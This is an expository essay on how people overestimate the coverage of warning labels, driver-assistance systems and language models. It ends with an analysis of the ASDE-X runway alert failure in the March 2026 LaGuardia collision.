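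A simplified version of their model, in which fact-checkers never make mistakes, shows how the inference works. Let t be the reader's initial probability that a headline is true and k the probability that somebody has checked it. A true headline never gets a warning. A false one escapes a warning only if nobody has checked it, which has probability 1 − k. So

P(true | no warning) = t / [t + (1 − t)(1 − k)]

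which is greater than t whenever k is above zero. If the reader starts at 50% and believes that fact-checkers have reached three quarters of all headlines, a headline without a warning becomes 80% likely to be true. If she believes they have reached 5%, it becomes 51% likely. The inference is therefore sound in itself, and its size depends on k, the reader's estimate of coverage. A reader who believes that k is 75% when it is really 5% draws a valid conclusion from a false premise.

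Pennycook and colleagues tested the prediction in two experiments with American participants recruited online. In the first, 5,271 people rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. For some participants, six of the false headlines carried the tag "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", which Facebook had introduced after the 2016 election. The tag lowered the rated accuracy of false headlines from 0.220 to 0.187 on a scale from 0 to 1. The rated accuracy of untagged false headlines rose from 0.220 to 0.229, and that of true headlines rose from 0.530 to 0.542.

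The rise for untagged headlines is tiny but statistically clear because the sample was large. The tag was easy to overlook, and only some people seem to have drawn the inference. When asked what the absence of a tag meant, 21.5% of respondents said that fact-checkers had verified the headline.

The second experiment used a much more obvious mark, the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture. The 1,568 participants said whether they would consider sharing each headline. Those who saw no stamps said yes to 29.8% of false headlines. Those who saw stamps on three quarters of the false headlines said yes to 16.1% of the stamped headlines and 36.2% of the unstamped false headlines.

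A third group saw "FALSE" on three quarters of the false headlines and "TRUE" on three quarters of the true ones. People in this group were willing to share only 26.9% of the unstamped false headlines, slightly fewer than when there were no stamps at all. The share of participants who thought that fact-checkers had verified the unstamped headlines fell from 38.3% to 16.0%. This is good evidence for the inference account. The third group saw twice as many stamps, so a simple pull on attention should have been at least as strong. Instead, the effect disappeared once the lack of a stamp could only mean that a headline was unchecked. However, willingness to share unstamped true headlines also fell, from about 40% to 35%.

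Whether warnings do more good than harm depends on how many false headlines get one. Pennycook and colleagues estimate that warnings will increase the average credibility and spread of false news if fact-checkers tag fewer than a third of false headlines. Their averages for sharing fit this estimate. They show a gain of 13.7 points on each tagged headline and a loss of 6.4 on each untagged one, which balance when 32% are tagged. For rated accuracy, the gains and losses balance at about 21%. Both figures assume that the loss on each untagged headline stays the same as tags become rarer, but according to the formula it should shrink if readers notice how rare the tags are.

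### Does explaining the labels remove the effect?

Mitrevska and colleagues write that the implied truth effect persists even when researchers explain the labelling policy to participants. If so, telling people how much has been checked may not correct their beliefs about coverage. The claim rests on Pennycook's second experiment. Before they saw any headlines, participants learned that the fact-checking site Snopes had checked 75% of them. Those in the group with only "FALSE" stamps also learned that an unstamped headline could be either unchecked or checked and found true. They were still more willing to share unstamped headlines.

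But the explanation gave participants who understood it a good reason to trust unstamped headlines more. In that group, 16 of the 20 unstamped headlines were true, compared with 16 of the 32 headlines overall. Even the 38.3% who answered "checked and verified" were not far wrong, since a 75% checking rate implies that fact-checkers had verified about 12 of the 20. The most accurate answer, that an unstamped headline could be either verified or unchecked, was not among the options, but 6.3% of participants wrote it in.

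The result shows that people respond to an absent warning when they know that coverage is high, but not whether they would still do so after learning that coverage is low. It also doesn't show how much difference the explanation made, because every participant in the second experiment received one. The first experiment gave no explanation, but comparing the two wouldn't isolate its effect, because the first also used a fainter tag and asked participants to rate each headline's accuracy before saying whether they would share it. A better test would tell some participants that fact-checkers had reviewed only 5% of the headlines, tell others nothing, and compare how the two groups treated headlines with no warning.

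### Labels on AI-generated images

A fact-check warning is about whether a claim is true. Johansson, Enock and colleagues (2022), in *How can we combat online misinformation?*, class it separately from a provenance cue, which gives the source and editing history of a picture or recording. An "AI-Generated" label is close to a provenance cue. It doesn't show whether the accompanying story is true, because both real photographs and AI-generated pictures can illustrate true or false stories.

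Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, tested whether people separate the question of whether an image is AI-generated from the question of whether the claim beside it is true. In April 2025 they showed 24 simulated social media posts to 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union. The posts combined human-made or AI-generated images with true or false claims, six of each combination. One group saw no labels, another saw a label on every AI-generated image, and the third group saw labels that were wrong for one in three posts. Participants said whether they believed each claim.

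Participants correctly rejected 84.9% of false claims with AI-generated images when the images were labeled, and 82.1% when they were not. But people who saw labels were less likely to believe true claims with AI-generated images, and more likely to believe false claims with human-made ones. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones (d′ fell from 0.47 to 0.41). They seem to have taken a label as a sign that the claim was false, and the absence of a label as a sign that it was true.

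An AI label is not designed to detect a false claim beside a real photograph, and this experiment is the clearest evidence here that labels can make such claims harder to spot. In the group where every AI-generated image had a label, 67.3% of participants still said they had noticed some without one. The question may have prompted that answer, but it suggests that people can doubt a tool's accuracy at its own task and still rely on it for a task it does not do.

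Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest two ways the label could have had this effect, though the experiment cannot distinguish between them. People may have trusted the platform to label every false claim, which would be the implied truth effect combined with a misunderstanding of the label. Or the labels may have made people more concerned about AI-generated deception and less concerned about ordinary photographs used misleadingly. The second explanation is a form of the attention account, though it concerns what people worry about more than where they look.

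### Why the effect appears in some studies and not others

Altay and Gilardi, however, tested AI labels on news headlines and found no such spillover, according to Höltervennhoff and colleagues. The difference between text and images may explain this result. A photograph looks like evidence, so a hint that it is genuine could easily strengthen the claim beside it, whereas a hint that a person wrote a headline is weaker support because people write false headlines too. This is conjecture, since no experiment described here compared text and images under the same conditions.

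Labels may also make readers distrust unlabelled items. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) cites earlier research in which misinformation labels also reduced trust in unrelated information. This is the opposite of the implied truth effect. If both effects occur at once, a study could find no overall change in trust in unlabelled items even though some readers trusted them more and others less.

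Wang and colleagues tested for one form of this wider distrust, general concern about online misinformation, among 3,861 British adults who each read one news article. An AI label lowered the article's rated accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale but did not increase that concern. Nobody judged an unlabelled article after seeing a labelled one, so the result is not evidence against the implied truth effect.

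The share of items with a label and the meaning of the label also matter. The table shows the share of false items that were labelled in each experiment, and the share of unlabelled items that were true. Half of all the items in each experiment were true.

| Experiment and labels | False items with a label | Unlabelled items that were true | Response to unlabelled false items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennycook and colleagues, "Disputed" | 50% | 67% | Rated accuracy rose from 0.220 to 0.229 |
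| Pennycook and colleagues, "FALSE" only | 75% | 80% | Willingness to share rose from 29.8% to 36.2% |
| Pennycook and colleagues, "FALSE" and "TRUE" | 75% | 50% | Willingness to share fell from 29.8% to 26.9% |
| Höltervennhoff and colleagues, "AI-Generated" | 50% | 50% | Belief rose for claims with human-made images |

In Pennycook's experiments, people trusted unlabelled items more only when those items really were more likely to be true, and the increase was much smaller than the formula would justify. In the AI-image experiment, an unlabelled post was no more likely to be true than a labelled one, but people still trusted unlabelled false claims more. They must have already associated AI with falsehood. That association may be reasonable for social media in general, but nothing in the posts supported it.

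Readers can overestimate what a set of marks covers in two separate ways. A reader can know that a warning means "false" and still think fact-checkers have looked at far more headlines than they have. Publishing the share they have checked might correct that. It would not help a reader who thinks an AI label is a verdict on the claim, because misleading photographs would remain unmarked even if every AI-generated image had a label.

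## How names and past success widen the assumed range

People usually learn a tool's name before they see it flag anything, so they can form a belief about what it covers from the name alone. A driver can tell from the name "blind-spot monitor" where the system looks, but she has to guess what it looks for. After some use, she may also judge how it would do on other tasks from how it did on the ones she has seen. Researchers have studied both kinds of guess mostly by asking people what they think a tool can do, so most of the results below concern users' beliefs about scope rather than missed events.

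### What drivers infer from a name

Several car makers sell systems that steer within a lane while also controlling speed and following distance. This is called Level 2 or partial automation, and the driver must watch the road throughout. *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reported a 2018 telephone survey of 2,005 American drivers about five such systems then on the market. Each driver heard two of the names, chosen at random, and said whether various activities would be safe while the system was running. About 800 people judged each name. The interviewers did not mention the car brand or explain what the system did.

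The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which ran the survey, reports in *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) that 48% of those asked about Tesla's Autopilot thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel. The figure was 33% or lower for Traffic Jam Assist, Super Cruise, Driving Assistant Plus and ProPilot Assist. Six percent thought a nap would be safe with Autopilot, compared with 3% for the others. Few people thought this, but those who did must have believed that the system handles everything.

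Respondents were randomly assigned a name, so the names must account for the difference. However, some respondents had probably read about Tesla's Autopilot, and the survey cannot separate the effect of the word itself from the effect of what they had read about the system. No group judged a system without a name, so it is also unclear how many people would have thought hands-off driving was safe anyway.

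The respondents' answers did not match what the systems could do. Super Cruise was the only one of the five that did not warn drivers who let go of the wheel, because it used a camera to check where they were looking. Hands-off driving was therefore closest to being acceptable with Super Cruise, yet at most a third of respondents thought it was safe with that system.

Regular users of these systems answered differently. For *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2023) surveyed 200 users of Super Cruise, 202 of ProPILOT Assist and 202 of Autopilot in 2021. They found that 53% of Super Cruise users, 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of ProPILOT Assist users were comfortable treating the system as self-driving. Super Cruise had the highest figure this time, and ProPILOT Assist had the lowest despite having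 "pilot" in its name.

Among Super Cruise users, 54% said they at least sometimes looked away from the road for more than a few seconds with the system on, and 12% said they did so with it off. For ProPILOT Assist, which requires hands on the wheel, the figures were 22% and 10%. A likely reason for the difference is that General Motors designed Super Cruise to let drivers take their hands off the wheel under certain conditions. A driver who has done this many times without trouble may conclude that she doesn't need to watch the road either.

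The comparison isolates neither the effect of the name nor that of the design, because the owners also differed. About 61% of the Super Cruise users were 55 or older, compared with 31% of the Autopilot users. Nine in ten Super Cruise users answered by telephone, while most Tesla owners answered online. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) describes these users as comfortable treating their vehicles as "fully self-driving", but the survey question was whether they had ever felt comfortable letting the vehicle drive itself without supervision. Someone who once felt comfortable on an empty motorway could say yes and still know the system's limits.

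### Which limits owners did not know

*Vehicle Owners' Experiences with and Reactions to Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (McDonald, Carney and McGehee, 2018) reports the survey answers behind AAA's 80% figure for blind-spot monitors. The survey covered 1,212 owners, and about 510 of them answered detailed questions on each feature.

When asked to pick the blind-spot monitor's purpose from a list, 95% of owners correctly chose detecting another vehicle in the blind spot. But only 21% picked the correct statement about its limits, which was that such systems are not designed to detect vehicles passing at extremely high speed. Another 28% thought the monitors could accurately detect motorcycles, bicycles and pedestrians, and 18% thought they covered the road directly behind the car. In total, about 46% believed the monitor detected more than it does. A further 30% were unsure and 2% declined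 to answer.

Even 46% is a rough figure. Owners could pick only one statement, so those who believed the monitor covered both cyclists and the road behind had to leave one belief out. But an owner who knew it missed bicycles and had never thought about fast cars had no matching statement to pick.

87% of respondents knew the purpose of automatic emergency braking. A third did not know about blocked sensors, and most of that group were unsure of the answer. Only 8% thought they could rely on the system to prevent all rear-end collisions, and 4% thought it worked best in high glare. Respondents were therefore much more likely to be unaware of a limit than to definitely believe it didn't exist.

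The table compares five features. The last three columns do not always add up to 100% because the figures are rounded and some owners declined to answer.

| Feature | Limit or behaviour in question | Knew it | Chose a false statement | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward collision warning | Drivers cannot rely on it exclusively | 77% | 3% | 19% |
| Lane departure warning | It does not respond if the driver is signalling in the direction of the drift | 73% | 7% | 18% |
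| Automatic emergency braking | Dirt, ice or snow may block its sensors | 67% | 11% | 21% |
| Adaptive cruise control | It may accelerate when the vehicle ahead leaves its detection zone | 58% | 25% | 14% |
| Blind-spot monitor | It is not designed to detect extremely fast vehicles | 21% | 46% | 30% |

An accurate name does not always prevent mistakes. Forward collision warning only warns the driver, but 29% of owners thought it would also apply the brakes, and 15% thought lane departure warning could steer the car back into its lane. Many cars combine a warning with automatic braking or steering, so the mistake is harmless for their drivers, who may not care which feature does what. But an owner whose car has only the warning could be expecting it to brake.

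An older survey that McDonald and colleagues review shows how serious such a mistake can be. It covered more than 1,500 owners of cars with a radar-based backing aid, which helps drivers avoid obstacles while reversing. On average, 81% were unaware of any limitations and believed that the device would detect pedestrians, children and pets. Its makers had designed it for stationary obstacles, so a child running behind the car was outside its scope, though many owners may have thought it was there to prevent that kind of accident.

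Such beliefs are also linked to riskier driving. In another study from the same review, drivers who were unaware or unsure of the limits of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead, were more likely to use it on winding roads than drivers who knew them. This is a correlation, and people who take more risks may also be less interested in the system's limits.

### What buyers hear from sellers

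Sellers could correct the impression a product's name gives, but many say little about the product's limits. McDonald and colleagues describe a study in which researchers posed as customers at 18 dealerships. Six salespeople explained the safety features thoroughly, and two gave incorrect information that mattered for safety.

More recent evidence suggests this has not changed much. In *Perceptions of and Experiences with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Mason, Reyes and colleagues (2026) surveyed 3,466 American drivers in August and September 2025, mainly about adaptive cruise control and lane centring. Fewer than one in six buyers, whether their car was new or used, said the seller had told them what conditions the systems needed or when they might not work as expected.

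Buyers of new cars reported slightly longer explanations and more favourable opinions of the technology than buyers of used cars. They also rated their own understanding higher. Mason and colleagues then tested both groups with 28 true-or-false statements, such as the false claim that adaptive cruise control brakes with full power when a frontal crash is imminent. The groups did equally well, both showing a moderate but incomplete understanding. New-car buyers also differed in age, income and other ways, so sales talk may not be what made them more confident. The sample came from a crowdsourcing website and may not represent drivers in general.

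### Generalising from one task to another

A tool's name matters most to people who have not used it. As they use it, its past successes become a stronger reason to trust it, and they extend that trust to tasks they have not tried. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this step the *human generalization function*. It describes how seeing a language model's answer to one question affects a person's belief that it will answer another correctly.

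To measure it, they first asked people how likely a model was to answer a given question correctly. They then showed them a model's answer to a different question and let them revise the estimate. If b(x) is the first estimate for question x, and b(x | x′) is the estimate after seeing the answer to question x′, the change is

Δ = b(x | x′) − b(x)

The researchers collected 18,972 of these examples, using questions from 79 tasks in two standard sets of AI tests. The questions ranged from law and mathematics to logic puzzles. Participants judged an unnamed, hypothetical model, so its reputation could not influence them.

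For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. BERT, a small language model trained on the examples, could predict from the text of two questions whether they would, scoring 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. A prediction based only on whether the first answer was right scored 0.60. People were more likely to change their estimate after a wrong answer, with a predicted probability of 0.46 compared with 0.32 after a correct one. For example, a wrong answer in chemistry made them likely to revise their estimate for a question about metabolism, but a correct answer about a television sitcom did not affect what they expected in arithmetic.

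These inferences often failed. Llama-2 70B, one of the models in the study, worked out where Claire ended up after a series of position changes in a football team, but gave a wrong answer to an almost identical question about Alice. It also calculated an economic quantity correctly but got a basic sum wrong. In each case, people who saw the correct answer had become more confident that the model would get the other question right.

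Such mistakes can make a more capable tool less useful. Suppose tool A can do only arithmetic, while tool B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who sees that A can do only arithmetic, and asks it only arithmetic questions, always gets correct answers. If she concludes that B can do all mathematics and divides her questions equally among the three subjects, a third of its answers are wrong.

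Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight real models. They scored how well people's expectations matched each model's answers, using

score = yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, b is the person's estimated belief that it will, and α is the weight on wrong answers. They then scaled the average to lie between 0 and 1. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 had the highest score, 0.569. When a wrong answer counted 99 times as much, it had the lowest, 0.379, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, had the highest, 0.392. They conclude that larger models can give people false confidence.

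That conclusion depends on a gap of only 0.013, and on beliefs predicted by BERT rather than stated by people. The score weights wrong answers so heavily that it is close to the average of 1 − b over the questions a model got wrong. This means that, for all eight models, people would have put the chance of a correct answer to those questions at a little over 60%. The researchers also calculated the scores from random pairs of questions, most of which don't change anyone's beliefs, so the scores depend largely on what people expected initially. The study is better evidence that people generalise in regular ways than that they generalise worse with stronger models. The models it tested are also several generations old.

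### Why AI ability is uneven

Generalising from one success works well with people because human abilities tend to come together. Anyone who can do multivariable calculus almost certainly learned single-variable calculus first. Suppose half of all people can do each of two tasks, and 95% of those who can do one can also do the other. Seeing a stranger succeed at the first task should then raise an observer's confidence that the stranger can do the second from 50% to 95%. If a tool's abilities at the two tasks are unrelated, the same success should leave her confidence at 50%. If she raises it anyway, she is applying a sound inference about people to something that did not acquire its abilities the way people do.

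How well a language model does a task can depend on how often similar material appeared in its training text or on how the user words the question. Neither has much to do with how hard people find the task. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) uses the common term "jagged frontier" for the result, and mentions systems that can summarise vast amounts of text but miscount the letters in a common word. Examples like this date quickly as developers improve their models, but a user who sees one gap disappear still doesn't know where the others are.

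The unevenness is even greater in a single-purpose tool, such as the program that looks only for bleeding on head scans. A radiologist who is good at finding bleeding can also recognise tumours, so a user who sees the program match a radiologist may expect it to notice anything seriously wrong.

However, uneven ability does not mislead people who know its limits. Anthis and colleagues give the example of a calculator, which is superhuman at arithmetic but incapable of language. Nobody expects a calculator to proofread a letter, because its buttons and display leave little doubt about what it does. But an assistant that accepts any request in ordinary English gives users few clues about which requests it handles badly.

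### When the errors are on easy tasks

If people expect AI to struggle with the same tasks they do, they should be more surprised when it fails at an easy task than at a hard one. Earlier studies found that people judge a system less accurate after it gets something "easy" wrong. Anthis and colleagues tested whether such errors also make people less willing to use a tool.

In the study, 577 American participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, from simple chains of three boxes to larger diagrams with branches. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. Participants then saw new diagrams and bid for the chance to have the tool produce each one, with a reward of $0.50 if it succeeded. A computer drew a random price, and anyone whose bid was at least that high paid that price and used the tool. This rule gave participants a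 reason to bid what they thought the chance was worth.

More errors led to lower bids, which averaged $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Bids were also slightly lower after errors on easy diagrams ($0.23 on average) than after errors on hard ones ($0.25), but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.161).

Errors on easy diagrams shifted *performance expectancy* significantly more than errors on hard ones did (p = 0.036). Performance expectancy is a questionnaire measure of how much people expect AI to help them, with items such as "Using AI increases my productivity". The result is fragile because the published figures fit a one-sided test, which only looks for a difference in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.07. If the effect is real, people extended what they saw in a few diagrams to AI in general, while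 hardly changing what they would pay for this tool.

The finding on bids does not show that people ignore uneven ability, because it compares average bids across both simple and complex diagrams. A participant who had seen the tool fail on simple diagrams might have bid less for those and more for complex ones, leaving her average unchanged. The errors also followed an obvious pattern that participants could learn, and Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept an unusual pattern if it is clear. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI did bid less after five errors on simple diagrams than after five on complex ones.

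Every error in this experiment was on the kind of task the tool was meant to do, so the results only cover how such errors affect reliance. The experiment did not test whether success at drawing diagrams leads people to trust the same tool with other tasks, such as writing or mathematics.

### Does experience correct the belief?

Owners usually think that using a system teaches them how it works. In the survey by McDonald and colleagues, 90% of those with a blind-spot monitor said they understood it better after driving with it for a while, and 89% said they could explain it to others, but only 21% had picked the correct statement about its limits. Ninety percent had never been confused by its behavior, which is unsurprising if they only noticed it when it detected a car.

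Comparisons between owners and non-owners support this doubt. Mason and colleagues cite research in which owners of cars with adaptive cruise control answered 52% of questions about it correctly, and non-owners answered 47% correctly. The two groups had similar knowledge of its limitations. In a small simulator experiment that McDonald and colleagues describe, 24 drivers tried a lane departure warning at various speeds. The warning worked only above a minimum speed, but after five trials 20 of the drivers believed it worked at any speed.

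Experience may still teach people about limits that show up in ordinary use. Lane departure warning stays silent when a driver signals and changes lanes, and 73% of owners knew this. Adaptive cruise control speeds up when the car in front moves out of the way, and 58% knew that it might. Gaps in a blind-spot monitor's coverage rarely show up in ordinary use, and far fewer owners knew about them. The comparison is only suggestive, since the false answer options were harder to rule out for some features than for others. A better test would ask the same owners about both kinds of limit when they bought the car and again a year later.

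People may not understand a system's limit even when a display shows it. In a second study described by IIHS, 80 volunteers watched videos filmed from the driver's seat of a Mercedes whose instruments showed whether its adaptive cruise control had detected a vehicle ahead. Almost everyone understood the display when the system had detected a vehicle, but most struggled to understand what was happening when a vehicle was still too far away to detect, including those given a short explanation of the icons beforehand.

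Vafa and colleagues found that wrong answers change people's expectations more often than correct ones, so users should learn from an AI assistant's mistakes. But they have to recognise those mistakes first, which is hardest in the subjects they know least about. Most answers also do not affect what people expect on unrelated questions, so a user can keep a mistaken belief about a task she never checks despite long experience with other tasks. Someone who has had an assistant proofread hundreds of letters knows a lot about how well it finds spelling mistakes, but may have no idea whether it compares the prices in them with the price list.

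## What the runway alert system covered at LaGuardia in March 2026

A tool's coverage can also change with conditions. On the night of 22 March 2026, the system that warns controllers of runway collisions at New York's LaGuardia Airport could not track a fire truck waiting among other emergency vehicles, though it might well have tracked the truck if it had been alone.

At 11:37 pm, the truck drove onto runway 4 in front of Air Canada Express flight 8646, a regional jet landing from Montreal with 76 people on board. Both pilots died and six people were seriously injured. On 23 April, the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates such accidents, released its first findings in *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026), which gives no probable cause. The investigation was still going on in October, according to AVweb's *Business Jet Takes Off Without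 Clearance At LaGuardia*.

### How the system builds a track

The system, Airport Surface Detection Equipment, Model X (ASDE-X), is conventional software, not AI. It shows controllers the positions of aircraft and vehicles on tower displays and gives a visual and audible alert when it predicts a collision.

ASDE-X combines several sensors, including a surface radar and a network of radio receivers. The radar detects echoes, so it can find a vehicle that transmits nothing, but an echo does not identify the vehicle. The receivers locate transponders, which are radio units that send out an identifying signal. FAA's *Detailed Overview of Ground Systems*, a set of slides from the Federal Aviation Administration, which runs American air traffic control, explains the method, called *multilateration*. If a transponder at position x sends a signal that reaches receivers at a and b at times t_a and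 t_b, then

|x − a| − |x − b| = c(t_a − t_b)

where c is the speed of light. A difference of one microsecond means that the transponder is about 300 metres closer to one receiver than to the other. This puts it somewhere on a curve, a third receiver gives a second curve, and the transponder is where the two cross. Vehicles can also carry units that broadcast their own GPS position.

A processor combines the reports that seem to come from one object into a *track*, an estimate of the object's position and movement that it updates once a second. Software called safety logic then uses the tracks to predict where the objects will go. 123ATC's *Safety Logic System Alerts*, a copy of an entry in the FAA's glossary, defines an alert as a situation involving "two real safety logic tracks" that is about to lead to a collision. To issue an alert, the software therefore needs tracks for both the truck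 and the aircraft.

ASDE-X can track some vehicles that have no transponder. According to an early description, AVweb's *…Here's How It Works*, the radar picks up objects without transponders if they are larger than a minivan. FAA's *Facility Operation and Administration* (2014), an older edition of the agency's instructions to control towers, states that ASDE-X keeps its full core alerting when multilateration fails and only the radar is working. New tracks then start as unknown icons, which controllers have to label by hand. Unless the FAA has changed this since, the system is designed to issue alerts for objects that only the radar can detect.

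### Seven vehicles and two targets

The fire truck, call sign Truck 1, was one of seven vehicles on their way to another aircraft that had declared an emergency. The others were three more fire trucks, a tool truck, a stair truck and a police vehicle. None of the seven had a transponder. They gathered on a taxiway and waited to cross the runway. The radar detected them only intermittently there, and their echoes kept merging and separating because they stood close together. At the time of the accident, the tower display showed two targets for the seven vehicles.

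Merging radar echoes can make a stationary vehicle appear to move. Suppose two trucks stand still 40 feet apart, and the radar detects one of them in one second and a single merged echo midway between them in the next. The echo has moved 20 feet in a second, a speed of about 12 knots, though neither truck has moved. A second later there may be two echoes again, and the tracker has to estimate which one continues the old track. At LaGuardia, ASDE-X could not establish what the NTSB calls high-confidence tracks for the vehicles, so it could not compare Truck 1's path with the aircraft's and gave no alert.

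The designers could have let the software raise alerts from weaker tracks, but that would have caused more false alarms. *Surveillance Improvement Algorithms for Airport Surface Detection Equipment Model X (ASDE-X)* (Gertz and Grappel, 2007) describes tests at Dallas/Fort Worth, where false tracks, split tracks and sudden jumps in position had made runway warning lights operate wrongly. Gertz and Grappel wrote a filter that graded each report from false to real and discarded the doubtful ones unless radar supported them. They acknowledge that removing tracks can always do harm, though in testing they had not yet seen the filter remove a real track where it mattered. The Dallas system had no surface radar, so its errors were not the same as LaGuardia's, but the trade-off is similar, because a tracker that rejects doubtful echoes to reduce false alarms may also reject a real truck.

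It is debatable whether the system missed an event within its scope or the event fell outside it. ASDE-X is meant to prevent a landing aircraft from hitting a vehicle, and AP's *Seconds before LaGuardia crash, controller cleared the fire truck to cross* (2026) reports that NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said it had not worked as intended. This suggests a miss within scope. But nobody has reported a broken part, and technicians had done the weekly maintenance the day before. If the system could not have formed a track from those echoes even when working perfectly, the truck was outside its coverage at that moment.

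The FAA's terms do not settle how to classify the missing alert. In the glossary text copied by PilotsCafe's *Safety Logic System Alerts*, an "invalid non-alert" occurs when the design specifications required an alert and the software did not give one, and a "valid non-alert" occurs when the software correctly determines that no alert is required. Both terms describe the safety logic, which may have worked correctly on the tracks it received while the earlier tracking step failed. The preliminary report uses neither term. On the evidence so far, "out of scope under those conditions" is the better description, because making the same components more reliable would not have separated the echoes.

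### The last two minutes

The collision happened at about 23:37:24, according to the NTSB's timeline. The table shows the time remaining before the collision and the aircraft's distance from the taxiway where the truck crossed.

| Before impact | Aircraft | Truck 1 and the tower |
|---|---|---|
| 137 s | On a 5-mile final approach | The controller clears the aircraft to land |
| 97 s | 3.7 nautical miles away | The tool truck calls the tower, but another transmission blocks the call |
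| 40 s | 1.5 nautical miles away | The controller asks which vehicle needs to cross |
| 33 s | 1.2 nautical miles away | Red lights at the runway entrance turn on; Truck 1 is standing about 460 feet from the runway |
| 20 s | About 4,400 feet away | The controller tells Truck 1 and the vehicles with it to cross |
| 17 s | About 3,700 feet away | Truck 1 repeats the clearance and starts to move |
| 12 s | About 2,550 feet away | The controller instructs another aircraft, then immediately tells Truck 1 to stop |
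| 7 s | Main wheels touch down 1,450 feet away | Truck 1 has passed the line where traffic waits, at 24 mph |
| 4 s | Braking begins | The controller again tells Truck 1 to stop; it is just over 100 feet from the runway |
| 3 s | Still braking | The red lights go out |
| 2 s | About 400 feet away | Truck 1 enters the runway at 30 mph |

An alert would have had little time to help. The truck stood still until 17 seconds before impact, so the system had no earlier movement to project. The controller first ordered it to stop between 12 and 9 seconds before impact. The later figure is from an NTSB briefing reported by AVweb, which put the order nine seconds before the cockpit recording ended. An alert could have brought the order forward by at most five to eight seconds, less the time the software and the controller needed to react.

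The gain might have been smaller still. Twelve seconds before impact, the aircraft was moving at 133 knots and would have reached the crossing in about 11 seconds, so its arrival was easy to predict. But a second earlier, the truck was 410 feet from the runway and moving at 10 knots. At a constant speed it would have taken 24 seconds to get there, well after the aircraft had passed. The truck was accelerating, so a simple projection would not have shown a collision until a few seconds later, when the controller may already have been ordering it to stop. The real safety logic may use other rules, such as how close a vehicle is to the runway, so this calculation cannot establish when ASDE-X would have given an alert. Homendy said that investigators needed to do more work to determine whether an alert could have prevented the crash.

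A controller's warning also has to reach the driver. The man operating the truck's water turret told investigators he heard "stop stop stop" on the radio but did not know who it was for. He then heard the order with the truck's name and noticed they were already on the runway.

### Why the runway entrance lights went out

Taxiways at LaGuardia have red *runway entrance lights* set into the route onto the runway. They warn drivers and pilots without involving the controller. ASDE-X turns them on when an aircraft is about to land or take off, and it needs only a track of the aircraft to do this. It had a good track that night, so the lights worked although the collision alert did not. They turned red 13 seconds before the controller told the truck to cross and stayed red for about 30 seconds.

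The lights went out about three seconds before the collision, as the truck reached the edge of the runway. The system is designed to turn off the lights at each taxiway two to three seconds before an aircraft rolling down the runway gets there. The NTSB does not give the reason, but it is probably to avoid holding up traffic waiting to cross. Truck 1 took about five seconds to get from the waiting line to the runway, even though it was already doing about 24 mph when it passed the line. A vehicle that started from rest at the line when the lights went out would take longer and arrive behind the aircraft.

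That reasoning assumes the vehicle has stopped for the lights. If it is already moving towards the runway, the lights can go out just before it meets the aircraft, so unlit entrance lights can mean either that no aircraft is coming or that one is two seconds away. There is no sign that this misled the crew of Truck 1, who had been driving towards red lights since they set off. The preliminary report does not explain why they continued. They may have given more weight to the controller's permission to cross than to the lights, but the interviews it summarises do not mention the lights.

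The crew also had a tablet that showed their own position and other traffic. It could alert them when they approached a runway, but it could not detect or warn of an impending collision. A crew with permission to cross would have learned nothing new from an alert that a runway was ahead. Investigators have kept the tablet to download its data.

### A gap the FAA had already described

Ten months before the collision, the FAA encouraged airports to fit their vehicles with transmitters that broadcast position and call sign, and federal money was available to buy them. The advice was in the FAA's *Improve Airfield Safety with Vehicle Movement Area Transmitters (VMATs)* (2025), a notice to airport operators dated 12 May 2025 and numbered CertAlert 25-01. The notice is marked "advisory" and "non-directive" on its first page, so operators were free to ignore it. It does not mention that a group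 of vehicles without transmitters can prevent an ASDE-X alert, and it went to the people who buy equipment for airports, not to controllers. The NTSB had made no recommendation on the subject, though Homendy said after the crash that transponders should be standard, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

In a press release of 13 May 2026, the FAA (2026) says controllers see vehicles without transmitters only as blue diamonds with no identifying information. At LaGuardia there were two targets for seven vehicles, though a reader of the release could easily assume one diamond for each vehicle. A controller who counted the symbols would have been wrong about how many vehicles were waiting and which ones they were.

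The same release announced that the FAA would spend $16.5 million on transmitters for about 1,900 of its own vehicles, or roughly $8,700 each. It had been planning the work for months and sped it up after the collision. But the programme would not have equipped Truck 1, which belonged to the Port Authority, the agency that runs New York's main airports. The Port Authority has since announced that it will fit transponders to its airfield vehicles, according to CBS News' *Deadly LaGuardia Airport crash investigation prompts Port Authority to install transponders*. The FAA can pay for equipment at other airports and encourage them to use it, and more than 50 have expressed interest. Airlines and other companies also drive on airfields, so many airports will probably have both equipped and unequipped vehicles for some time.

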